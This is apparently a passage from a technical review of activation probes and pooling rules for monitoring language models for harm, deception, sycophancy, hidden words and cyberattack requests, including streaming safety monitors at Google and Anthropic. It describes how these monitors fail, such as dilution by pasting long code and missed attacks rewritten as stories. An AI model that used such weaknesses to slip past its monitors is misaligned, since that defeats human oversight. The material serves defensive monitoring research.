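The researchers then tried to predict which positions would be useful. They tested 13 signals from the model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token and the size of its hidden state, along with 234 combinations of two signals. A simple ranker that used only the position in the conversation and the part of the chat, and so didn't require running the model, did better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

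With this ranker, explaining 5 percent of positions was nearly as good as explaining all of them, except on deception. An audit counted as a success if at least one explanation revealed what the audit was looking for. The ranker kept 99.5 percent of the successes on OpenPromptInjection, 95.8 percent on the taboo models and 100 percent on Tensor Trust. Choosing the same number of positions at random kept 76.1, 59.4 and 100 percent. The ranker kept 81.3 percent on Liars' Bench, which tests deception and where the evidence can be in the system message, earlier turns and the final answer. When an audit needed three revealing explanations instead of one, the ranker kept only 56.8 percent of the successes on the taboo models, though 5 percent of one of those transcripts is only about four positions.

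The taboo models provide the best evidence that single states hold information the text doesn't. These are copies of the four models, fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without writing the word. The word appeared in the text of only 3 of the 384 transcripts. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, yet their explanations included the hidden word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

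The researchers used identical prompts for all three copies so that the verbalizer could not guess the word from nearby text. At the same position in one question, the explanations described the moon for one copy, ships for another and snow for the third. Across the shared prompt and template tokens, explanations named the right word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and one of the two wrong words at no more than 2.8 percent.

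A reader could often find evidence of the hidden instructions and the lies in the text. In the Llama model, 67.5 percent of the positions that revealed deception were in a system message, and most of these came from conversations in which that message told the model to lie. Within the replies, deception showed up at 3 to 5 percent of positions when the model was lying and at less than 1 percent otherwise. Generated tokens therefore hold some signal, but it is sparse, at least in the verbalizer's output.

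### Strong positions and useful averages

Much of the evidence for strong single positions comes from the prompt, where Wang and colleagues found no comparable gain from averaging:

| Evidence | Positions with a strong signal | Prompt or generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Last token of a passage | Text the model read |
| Ma and Rui | Rhyme word and newline | Prompt |
| Afzal and colleagues | Last prompt token; end of the solution | Both |
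| Zhang and colleagues | End of a chunk of reasoning | Generated |
| Orgad and colleagues | Exact answer tokens | Generated |
| Torrielli and colleagues, hidden instructions | Inside the injected text | Prompt and template |
| Torrielli and colleagues, hidden words | Scattered over the conversation | Both |

The template tokens in the last two rows mark who is speaking in a chat, and some of them come just before the model's reply. Hidden words were about as readable in the prompt as in the reply. In the Llama model, explanations named the word at 21 percent of positions in the user's message and 15 percent in the reply. In the largest Gemma model, the figures were 24 and 28 percent. So content that a model will conceal or use later can be present at many positions before the model starts its reply.

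A peak at one generated position is also compatible with a gain from averaging. Suppose a property shifts a probe's score by d_t at position t, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each score. The strongest position separates positive from negative examples by d_max. Averaging T positions reduces the noise to 1/√T, so the mean separates them by d_mean × √T in units of its own noise, where d_mean is the average shift. The mean therefore wins whenever

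d_mean > d_max/√T

If the noise is independent across 128 positions, their mean separates the examples as well as the strongest position does when the typical position has 9 percent of the strongest one's signal. If a fifth of the positions carried the full signal and the others none, roughly as the hidden words suggest, the mean would separate the examples 2.3 times as well as a single position with the full signal. But if the noise stayed the same for ten tokens at a time, the mean would do only 0.7 times as well.

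For truthfulness, positions seem to share much of their noise. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at Mistral's last generated token. If 30 positions were each that good and made independent errors, averaging their scores would give an AUROC above 0.99. HaMI, which combines scores from several tokens, reached at most 0.90 on its own datasets. Positions in the same answer probably tend to be wrong together, for instance when the model's states represent a common misconception as true. Averaging can't remove errors that all the positions share, so when errors are shared, finding the strongest position may matter more than including the others.

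In practice, the answer's position is hard to find because "Hartford" could come anywhere in a response, as in the toy model of a shifting location. Orgad and colleagues used a second language model to mark the answer, which works when a response contains one short answer. A description of a power station has no single answer to mark. Its location, fuel and chimneys come up in different places, so a reader who wants all of them has to combine several positions, even if each is easy to read at one.

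## Probes for truth, harm and deception: one token or many

A monitor that reads several token positions has to combine many vectors into one output. It can pool the hidden states and then score the pooled vector, or score each token and then combine the scores. The order makes no difference for a linear probe with a mean, but it does with a maximum. Researchers have used the name "max pooling" for at least three different calculations.

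### Pooling before and after scoring

Let s_t = w · h_t + b be a linear probe's score at position t. One kind of max pooling keeps the highest token score:

S_max = max(s_1, …, s_T)

Another probe takes the largest value of each component over all positions, m_j = max(h_1,j, …, h_T,j), and scores the resulting vector as w · m + b.

Suppose a text has two tokens with the states (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The tokens score 2 and −2. Taking the maximum of each component across the two states gives the vector (2, 2), which scores 0. If w is (1, 1) instead, both tokens score 2, but the vector of maxima scores 4. The mean state is (1, 1), and its score equals the mean of the token scores in both cases.

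Fujikawa and Sato's best hallucination detector uses a third kind of max pooling, which takes the largest value of each learned feature across the tokens and scores those values. Like the component maximum but unlike the highest token score, this method can combine evidence from different tokens.

The highest token score also tends to rise with length. If the scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 averages 1.5 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2, so a long harmless text can outscore a short harmful one. A rolling window reduces this effect by averaging k neighbouring scores before taking the maximum:

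S_roll = max over t of (s_t + s_(t+1) + … + s_(t+k−1))/k

With k = 1 this is the highest token score, and with k = T it is the mean.

Attention pooling learns which positions to count. A second vector q, trained together with the probe, gives each position a weight:

a_t = e^(q · h_t) / Σ_i e^(q · h_i) and S_att = Σ_t a_t s_t

Because the weights sum to one, averaging the states with these weights and then scoring the average gives the same result. The weights the language model uses to gather information for its next token are different, and they did poorly in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A softmax probe has no q and derives the weights from the scores, for example by replacing q · h_t with κs_t. Setting κ to 0 gives the mean score, and a very large κ gives the highest score.

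The rules can rank the same two texts in opposite ways. Suppose each text has eight tokens:

| Rule | Text A: the third token scores 4, the rest 0 | Text B: every token scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rolling window, k = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax, κ = 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Highest token score | 4 | 1 |

Text A should rank higher than text B if a single token can determine whether a text has the property, as a password in a leaked document would, but lower if the property belongs to the text as a whole.

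### Forecasting harm from a model's reasoning

The largest gap between probes that read one token and probes that read many appears in models that reason in writing before they reply. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the reply would be harmful. They studied seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: several from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families and a Llama model trained to reason. A separate classifier labelled the replies.

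The reasoning text alone is an imperfect guide to whether the reply will be harmful. In 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful. In one case, the reasoning contained a plan to suggest only harmless prank calls, but the reply proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker who needed help.

The researchers trained each probe on four kinds of text. Two placed existing examples in a template that asks whether the content is harmful, one used the same examples in ordinary chat format, and one used reasoning that the model had written itself. The table averages their results over the seven models, with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100:

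| Training text | Last token | Mean | Maximum of learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, in a template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Request and reply, in a template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Existing examples in chat format | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Average | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Reading only the last token did worse than both pooled readings in all 28 combinations of model and training text. The single-token score, a probability between 0 and 1, also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a verdict based on one token depends heavily on which token the probe reads.

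The difference between the mean and the last token can be attributed to the positions, because both used the same type of classifier. The 1.2-point difference between the mean and the maximum can't be attributed to the positions, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a more flexible classifier for the maximum, a small neural network trained on each of 12 to 14 layers. The maximum was also ahead in only 18 of the 28 combinations.

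The learned features matter more than that comparison suggests. Taking the maximum over raw states in three Qwen3 models lowered AUROC from 96.4 to 88.9, from 94.5 to 89.3 and from 95.9 to 94.4. Fujikawa and Sato's hallucination detectors showed the same pattern. Replacing the maximum with attention pooling made almost no difference in three of four models and lowered the fourth's score by four points.

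A rounding error nearly changed the conclusion about mean pooling, which performed close to chance in the version the researchers submitted for review. Their classifier subtracts one number in the thousands from another to get a difference of about 1. They had run it in a 16-bit format that represents numbers of that size only in steps of 8 to 16, so the difference was lost. Running the same probes in 32 bits restored it. A probe's arithmetic can magnify small errors that may be harmless in the hidden state itself.

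Pooling over the whole sequence also includes the prompt, and a request for harmful content is already a warning sign. A classifier that followed the probe's scores over time reached 90.6 with the prompt and only the first 5 percent of the reasoning (about 30 tokens at the median length of 592), compared with 94.4 with all of the reasoning. Most of the forecast was therefore available near the start. The result is strong evidence that the final token is a poor place to read this property, but much weaker evidence that the property is spread over the generated text.

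For comparison, three language models judged the reasoning text directly. The best averaged 82.2, above the average for last-token probes and well below the pooled probes. But the judges didn't receive the prompt, so the comparison can't show how much information the hidden states contain beyond the text.

### The score over time

Pooling gives one number per text, but a probe can also produce a score after every token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed this series by taking the maximum of each learned feature over the tokens so far:

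u_t,j = max(φ_j(h_1), …, φ_j(h_t)) and p_t = σ(w · u_t + b)

Here φ_j is a learned feature and σ turns a score into a probability. The full version combines the scores of several layers before applying σ. Each feature can only rise as the text goes on, but p_t can still fall because some features are evidence against harm.

They then described each series with 55 features in six groups:

- overall level, such as the mean, the maximum and the variance
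- trend, such as the slope and the largest fall from a peak
- differences between the first, middle and last third of the reasoning
- the jump from the prompt to the reasoning
- persistence, such as the longest run of tokens above 0.7
- the position of the peak, and how the reasoning's level compares with the prompt's

If p_t rises from 0.2 to 0.8, falls to 0.5 and ends at 0.7, the largest fall is 0.3. The series recovers two thirds of that fall, and the ratio of the final value to the peak is 0.88. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, made a forecast from these features.

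The researchers trained probes on each of four safety datasets and tested them on all four, which gave 112 combinations with seven models. In each, they compared the forecast with a static probe, meaning the value of p_t at the end of the reasoning:

| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average gain | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | 21.7 | 34 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | 6.8 | 27 |
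| 80 or above | 49 | 0.0 | 28 |

All 14 statistically significant losses were in the bottom row. Following the score over time therefore helps when a probe performs badly on the data, but has no effect on average when the probe already works.

Some of the largest gains came where the static probe was worse than guessing. On the Aegis dataset, the static probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7, and the forecast from the series reached 80.2. Reversing the static probe's ranking would already have given 69.3, but knowing to reverse it would have required labelled examples from Aegis.

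The random forest also had better training labels, because it learned from what each model went on to write, while the probe learned from labels that came with the existing examples. Some of the forest's features, such as the mean and the variance, don't depend on the order of the tokens. The gain therefore shows that the scores at many tokens contain more information than the final score does, but not that their order matters. For harm, two of the six groups of features gave nearly the full accuracy.

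The features that mattered most for harm described where the score settled, such as the ratio of its final value to its peak, while those that mattered most for mistakes in mathematics described how much the score fluctuated. On one set of mathematics problems, the series beat the static probe by 6.3 points on average when the researchers held out one category at a time. But in the five models outside the Gemma family, the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

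Both methods missed most of the 508 harmful replies that followed safe-looking reasoning, which are the cases that most need a monitor. The static probe caught 38.4 percent of them and the forecast from the series caught 42.1 percent, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe replies. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Truth and sentiment at the end of a text

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, got nearly the opposite result from texts that the models read but did not write. For truth, they used questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, paired with 5,882 reference answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

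Their probe is a formula rather than a trained network. If μ_1 and μ_0 are the average states of the two classes and Σ records how the states vary within each class, the direction is

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_1 − μ_0)

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the variation counts. With a very large λ, the direction simply runs from one average to the other. With a smaller λ, the probe gives less weight to directions in which states of the same class differ a lot.

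At the last token, this probe had an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969 for truth and 0.968 to 0.983 for sentiment. Taking the highest token score instead lowered the AUROC for both properties in all three models, by 0.051 to 0.101 for truth and 0.043 to 0.078 for sentiment. Averaging the states lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016 for truth, and two of those three losses were statistically significant. For sentiment, averaging raised it by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

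The researchers qualify their result for the maximum because they computed the direction w from last-token states and then applied it to every token, although states in the middle of a text may differ in their averages and variation. For the mean, they recomputed w from averaged states. They also applied this second direction to every token, which was never better than using the last token, but they did not fit a direction to the states at all positions. Their result shows that a probe made for the end of a text transfers badly to the middle, but a probe made for every token might do better.

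### High stakes, deception and sycophancy

The choice of rule seems to depend on the property, even with the same model and training method. The best-known comparison concerns high-stakes requests, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, using examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests for help with crimes.

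Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best and performed similarly, while using the last token did consistently poorly. Taking the highest token score or using a rolling window of 40 tokens worked almost as well as the best methods on a set of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that particular words may reveal the stakes in those conversations, whereas most of the other texts require the context of the whole conversation. Mean pooling did best with few training examples, probably because it has no weights to learn.

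Attention pooling can also learn to give too much weight to the wrong tokens. In one example, the token "jammer" had a high score for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. In another, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. It stopped flagging the question when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

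Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared three properties in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed probe directions in two ways, by logistic regression and by taking the difference between the averages of the two classes. Both methods scored supplied text that differed from the training examples:

| Method and positions | Deception in role play | High stakes | Sycophancy |
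|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of averages, mean | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

For high stakes, the mean beats the last token with both methods, in agreement with McKenzie and colleagues. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, the last token beats the mean. In these examples, a professor states a belief such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply is either "I think 18 − 12 = 5" or "I think 18 − 12 = 6". The two replies differ only in the final number, so an average includes many tokens that are the same in both. The attention probe can learn to focus on the answer token, and in one example it gave that token 38 percent of its weight.

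The sycophancy probes may partly detect that the model is repeating the user's answer, which also happens when the user is right. These honest agreements made up 29 percent of the negative training examples, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure how well the probes separate them from sycophantic ones.

For deception, the method determines whether the mean over tokens or the last token works better. In the role-play test, the mean scored 0.15 higher than the last token with logistic regression, but 0.015 lower with the difference of averages. In another test, an honest and a deceptive scenario ended with the same reply, so only the earlier context could distinguish them. With the difference of averages, both readings worked well, scoring 0.992 for the mean and 0.959 for the last token. That test had only 54 examples, but it shows that the state at the last token of a reply can reflect a setting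 described many tokens earlier.

### Topics in company reports

In a study from outside safety research, the best method depended on the topic. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used probes to decide whether sentences from company reports and news articles dealt with environmental, social or governance matters. They tested four models, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. The last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental sentences, at 95.1 percent, while max pooling gave the highest for social and governance sentences, at 92.2 and 86.4 percent. They pooled the raw states, so max pooling here means taking the maximum of each component across tokens.

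Their setup favoured the last token because they wrapped each sentence in an instruction about the topic, typically ending in "Answer:". The final state therefore always came from the same kind of position, where the model had to produce a verdict next. The probe's accuracy still depended on the instruction's wording. Across seven instructions for governance, it varied by 3 to 5 points with the last token. For one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, it varied by only 1.4 points with max pooling.

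Hazenoot and colleagues also asked whether a probe can measure how much of a text deals with a topic. They built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many sentences were on the topic. The rank correlation between this number and the mean-pooled score was 0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever pooling rule had been most accurate on single sentences. The best rule for detecting a topic may therefore be poor at measuring how much of a text covers it. Mean pooling tracks the amount because each sentence on the topic adds to the total, whereas the highest token score would change little after the first such sentence.

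### Testing explanations for the disagreement

The table compares the results. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' AUROC values are on the same 0-to-1 scale as the others, and Bajwa and Poesio's are for logistic regression.

| Study | Property | Text source | Positions pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Harm in the coming reply | Prompts and the model's own reasoning | Prompt and reasoning | Last 0.720, mean 0.913, feature maximum 0.925 |
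| Sadeghi and Becker | Truth | Supplied answers | Answer | Last 0.957–0.969; mean slightly lower; highest score 0.051–0.101 lower |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment | Supplied reviews | Whole review | Last 0.968–0.983; mean about equal; highest score 0.043–0.078 lower |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High stakes | Supplied requests and conversations | Whole text | Attention, softmax and mean best; last poor |
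| Bajwa and Poesio | High stakes | Supplied conversations | All messages | Last 0.686, mean 0.774, attention 0.755 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception | Supplied role play | Reply | Last 0.554, mean 0.706, attention 0.657 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophancy | Supplied one-line replies | Reply | Last 0.847, mean 0.825, attention 0.861 |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | Topic | Supplied sentences | Text in an instruction | Last best for one topic, component maximum for two |

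Text length doesn't fully explain whether pooling or the last token works better. Pooling has its largest advantage on reasoning texts of several hundred tokens, and the last token does better on one-line replies about arithmetic. But the Yelp reviews ran to 120 words, and a single state at the end did about as well as the mean. The two example conversations that Bajwa and Poesio print for the high-stakes dataset have only 56 and 62 scored tokens, yet the last token was clearly worse on that dataset. Evidence has more room to spread out in a long text, but the last state can still hold it.

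Whether the model wrote the text itself explains even less. Only Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested states from text the model had generated, but last-token probes also did poorly at detecting high stakes in conversations the model was given. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging across tokens helped in every observer model that read other models' answers. Authorship could matter only through what the text contains or how closely it matches the model's own predictions. None of these studies used the same probes to test the same reasoning in both the model that wrote it and another model.

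Where the property is expressed explains more of the pattern. A short answer can become false with its last word, so the evidence isn't complete until the end of the answer. The same is true of the sycophantic replies. Sentiment and stakes usually show up in several places, and averaging over tokens does at least as well as using the last token for both, though the advantage is large only for stakes. This explanation also fits the finding by Orgad and colleagues that wrong answers were easiest to detect at the answer itself rather than at the end of a longer response.

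Even in the arithmetic replies, the evidence may be spread over more than one token. In each example that Bajwa and Poesio print, the scored part has 11 tokens. If only one of them carried the signal and all 11 added equal, independent noise, the mean would separate the classes only about 0.3 (1/√11) times as well as that token. Their AUROC values for the difference of averages, 0.802 and 0.879, imply a ratio of about 0.73 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The other tokens must therefore carry some signal or add little noise. Low noise is plausible because those tokens are mostly the same template.

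The remaining explanation is how closely the token positions used in training match those used in the test. In the harm experiment, the gap between the mean and the last token was 31 points when the training text was a reply in a template and 10 points when it was the model's own reasoning. The templates end with the words "The above content is". A last-token probe trained on them learns from the state at "is", where the model is about to name a category, but is then tested on the state at the end of a chain of reasoning. With the reply-only template, the last-token probes for two models scored 35.3 and 39.5, worse than guessing. The mean covers many kinds of token in both training and the test, so it depends less on any one of them.

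The same mismatch could explain much of the role-play result. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on statements with the last five words removed, so the last-token probes were trained on mid-sentence states but tested on the end of a complete reply. With logistic regression, the last-token AUROC fell from 0.996 on the type of text used in training to 0.554 on role-play, while the AUROC for the mean over tokens fell from 1.000 to 0.706.

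In Sadeghi and Becker's study, the mismatch instead affected the maximum, which applied a direction to positions it hadn't been fitted to and lost in all six cases. Their last-token probe was trained on the ends of answers and reviews and then applied to the ends of similar ones. The two studies that seem to disagree most therefore agree that the method applied to unfamiliar positions did badly.

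Mismatch doesn't explain the whole gap between the last token and the mean. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on the model's own reasoning, the last token still scored about 10 points below the mean, with a gap of 4 points in Qwen3-14B and 21 in Gemma-4-31B. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the prompt, since the mean includes the prompt tokens directly and the last token reflects them only through attention. Training separate probes on the pooled prompt and the pooled reasoning would show how much of the mean's advantage comes from generated tokens.

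A high alignment score is therefore a poor guide to the best way to read a single property. A probe trained at the end of the answer works well for short answers in a fixed format. For reasoning or conversation, the mean is a safer starting point because it does well in most of these tests and doesn't require knowing where the evidence is.

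## Reading a model's state while it writes

Most of the probes so far read finished text. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer has to decide while the model is still writing it, and can average only over the tokens generated by then. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the resulting choice for providers whose products display text as the model generates it. They can hold the response back until a check finishes, which makes users wait, or display it immediately and risk users reading unsafe text before the check is done.

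Frequent checks by a second language model add delay and computation. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) avoids this by reading hidden states that the generating model computes anyway. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Scoring each token therefore adds little delay, but deciding what to conclude from the scores so far is harder.

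### Updating the score at each token

Every common pooling rule has a form that needs only the newest token's score s_t and a few stored numbers:

| Rule | Update at token t | Stored between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean | m_t = m_(t−1) + (s_t − m_(t−1))/t | m and t |
| Cumulative maximum | M_t = max(M_(t−1), s_t) | M |
| Rolling window of k tokens | R_t = R_(t−1) + (s_t − s_(t−k))/k | R and the last k scores |
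| Exponential moving average | E_t = αs_t + (1 − α)E_(t−1) | E |
| Attention-weighted average | A_t = A_(t−1) + (e^(g_t)/Z_t)(s_t − A_(t−1)) | A and Z |

The exponential moving average works like a rolling window, except that older tokens lose weight gradually instead of dropping out all at once. With α = 0.5, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

In the last row, g_t = q · h_t is the probe's measure of the token's relevance, and Z_t = Z_(t−1) + e^(g_t) is the sum of all the weights so far. A new token shrinks the softmax weights of all the earlier ones by the same factor, so attention pooling doesn't have to start again at every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) derive the update from this fact in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Suppose the first token scores 1 with a weight of 1, and the second scores 4 with a weight of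 3. Z becomes 4, so the average moves three quarters of the way from 1 to 4, to 3.25. Computing it from scratch gives the same result, (1 × 1 + 3 × 4)/4.

A probe that applies a nonlinear function to the mean state has to store the running mean of the whole vector. That takes thousands of numbers instead of one or two, but the amount still doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### Brief signals and false alarms

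Suppose a probe scores 5 on 10 consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token response and 0 on the rest. The mean over the response is 0.05, while the maximum and the highest average over a ten-token window are both 5. With a threshold of 3, the maximum and the window average raise an alarm, but the mean doesn't.

The running mean also depends on when the ten tokens come. If they open the response, the running mean starts at 5 and falls to 0.5 by token 100. If they come at the end, it never rises above 0.05. Among the other rules, the maximum reaches the threshold at the first of the ten tokens, a moving average with α = 0.5 at the second, and the ten-token window at the sixth.

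Attention pooling can preserve a brief signal, but only in texts up to a certain length. For the ten tokens to get half the total weight in a 1,000-token text, each needs 99 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its g must be 4.6 higher. In a 900,000-token text, each needs about 90,000 times the weight, so the gap must be 11.4. Training a probe on short texts does little to produce so large a gap.

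Rules that respond to brief signals also respond to brief errors. If a harmless token has a 0.1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

To bring this down to 0.1 percent per response, the rate per token would have to be about one in a million.

Neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, though. If errors came in blocks of ten tokens that all score alike, a response would contain only 100 independent chances for a false alarm, and the rate per response would be about 10 percent. This dependence also makes windows less useful, because averaging ten identical errors doesn't reduce the error. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on whole responses of realistic length, because the rate per token doesn't determine it.

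In the hallucination tests by Fujikawa and Sato, the feature maximum beat averaging on Mistral-Nemo by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. Both methods did better on the longer answers, but the maximum improved more. Dilution alone would not explain why averaging improved. In another of their three models, the gap was only about one point at both limits.

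### Google DeepMind's probes on very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed public account of dilution. They studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. The researchers trained them on 3,175 short examples and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. In the harmful prompts, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last collection of files.

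They compared several ways of combining tokens:

- A linear probe averaged its scores over all tokens. A variant took the highest exponential moving average, with α = 0.5.
- An attention probe passed each state through a small neural network, then computed several attention-weighted averages, called heads, and added them up.
- MultiMax replaced each head's average with the highest value that any token reached.
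- The rolling attention probe computed an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and took the highest window.
- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced further designs. The best one records both the highest and the lowest value of each feature.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

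| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 3.03 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 4.76 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 2.53 |
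| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 2.04 |

The linear mean caught 86 percent of the short attacks and less than 1 percent of the long ones. The attention probe failed in the same way, missing seven eighths of the long attacks and flagging none of the harmless long prompts. The arithmetic of weights above predicts this failure. Kramár and colleagues write in one passage that the attention probe flags too much on long inputs, but their results show the opposite.

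Taking the maximum instead causes false alarms on long prompts. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.76 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3 percent of ordinary short ones. A version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts, though the results of MultiMax probes varied a lot with their random starting values. Among the simple designs trained only on short prompts, averaging within a short window and then taking the maximum performed best.

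These false alarms were far from independent. The linear probe with the moving average flagged 1.01 percent of ordinary short prompts. If those prompts had been 10,000 tokens long, and every 10,000 tokens of a long prompt had carried the same separate risk, the probe would have flagged about 60 percent of the long prompts, but it flagged only 13.55 percent. The predicted rate would be even higher if the short prompts were shorter than 10,000 tokens. Some kinds of text evidently trigger a probe repeatedly, while others never do. The same probe flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

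Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Attention pooling was among the best methods on a dozen other classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2, where training and test texts came from the same source. It is a weak choice only when the probe is used on much longer texts than it was trained on.

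The weighted error hides much of this. It ranks the attention probe, which missed 88 percent of long attacks, above the MultiMax probe, which missed 0.4 percent, because false alarms on ordinary traffic are weighted so heavily. Those weights may well suit a company with few attackers and many customers, but the single number doesn't show that an attacker can defeat the attention probe by pasting in a lot of code.

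Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than any probe, but its inference cost was more than 10,000 times higher. The researchers therefore ran a probe first and sent only uncertain cases to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. None of the classifiers reliably caught deliberately disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42 percent of them, and Flash missed 21 percent.

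Google has deployed probes based on these findings in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and did not test whether a probe can flag a response partway through.

### Scoring a response as it appears

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic tested for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token as Claude writes, using the states from all layers together. A single flag blocks the rest of the response, so the monitor effectively uses the highest smoothed score so far.

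Such a probe has to score unfinished responses, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for that opening towards 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the probe's training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't decide the outcome. They also weighted the error at each position by e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening of a harmful response as harmless, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later. In a harmless response, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty. Each change lowered the success rate of attacks,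 and the two together lowered it most. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

However, a score of 0.5 for the shared opening is the correct forecast if half of such responses turn harmful. *Predict, Don't React* trains a text-based monitor to make this kind of forecast, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues did the same with hidden states. Which target is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking responses because they might turn harmful also blocks many harmless ones, but a forecast is a reasonable basis for sending a response to a more careful check.

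Anthropic's production system includes such a check. The probe screens every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal. The probe can use a sensitive rule because most of its false alarms only lead to some extra computation. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a large classifier on every exchange.

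People paid to break the system spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. They tested the probe and the classifier together, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the same arrangement against cyberattacks. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a probe on Fable's internal states screens all traffic, and a trained classifier examines what the probe escalates. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the flagged requests. The company weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. The card doesn't give the pooling rule.

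### What an average discards

Averages also lose the order of events. Here are the scores of a harm probe on two invented responses of six tokens:

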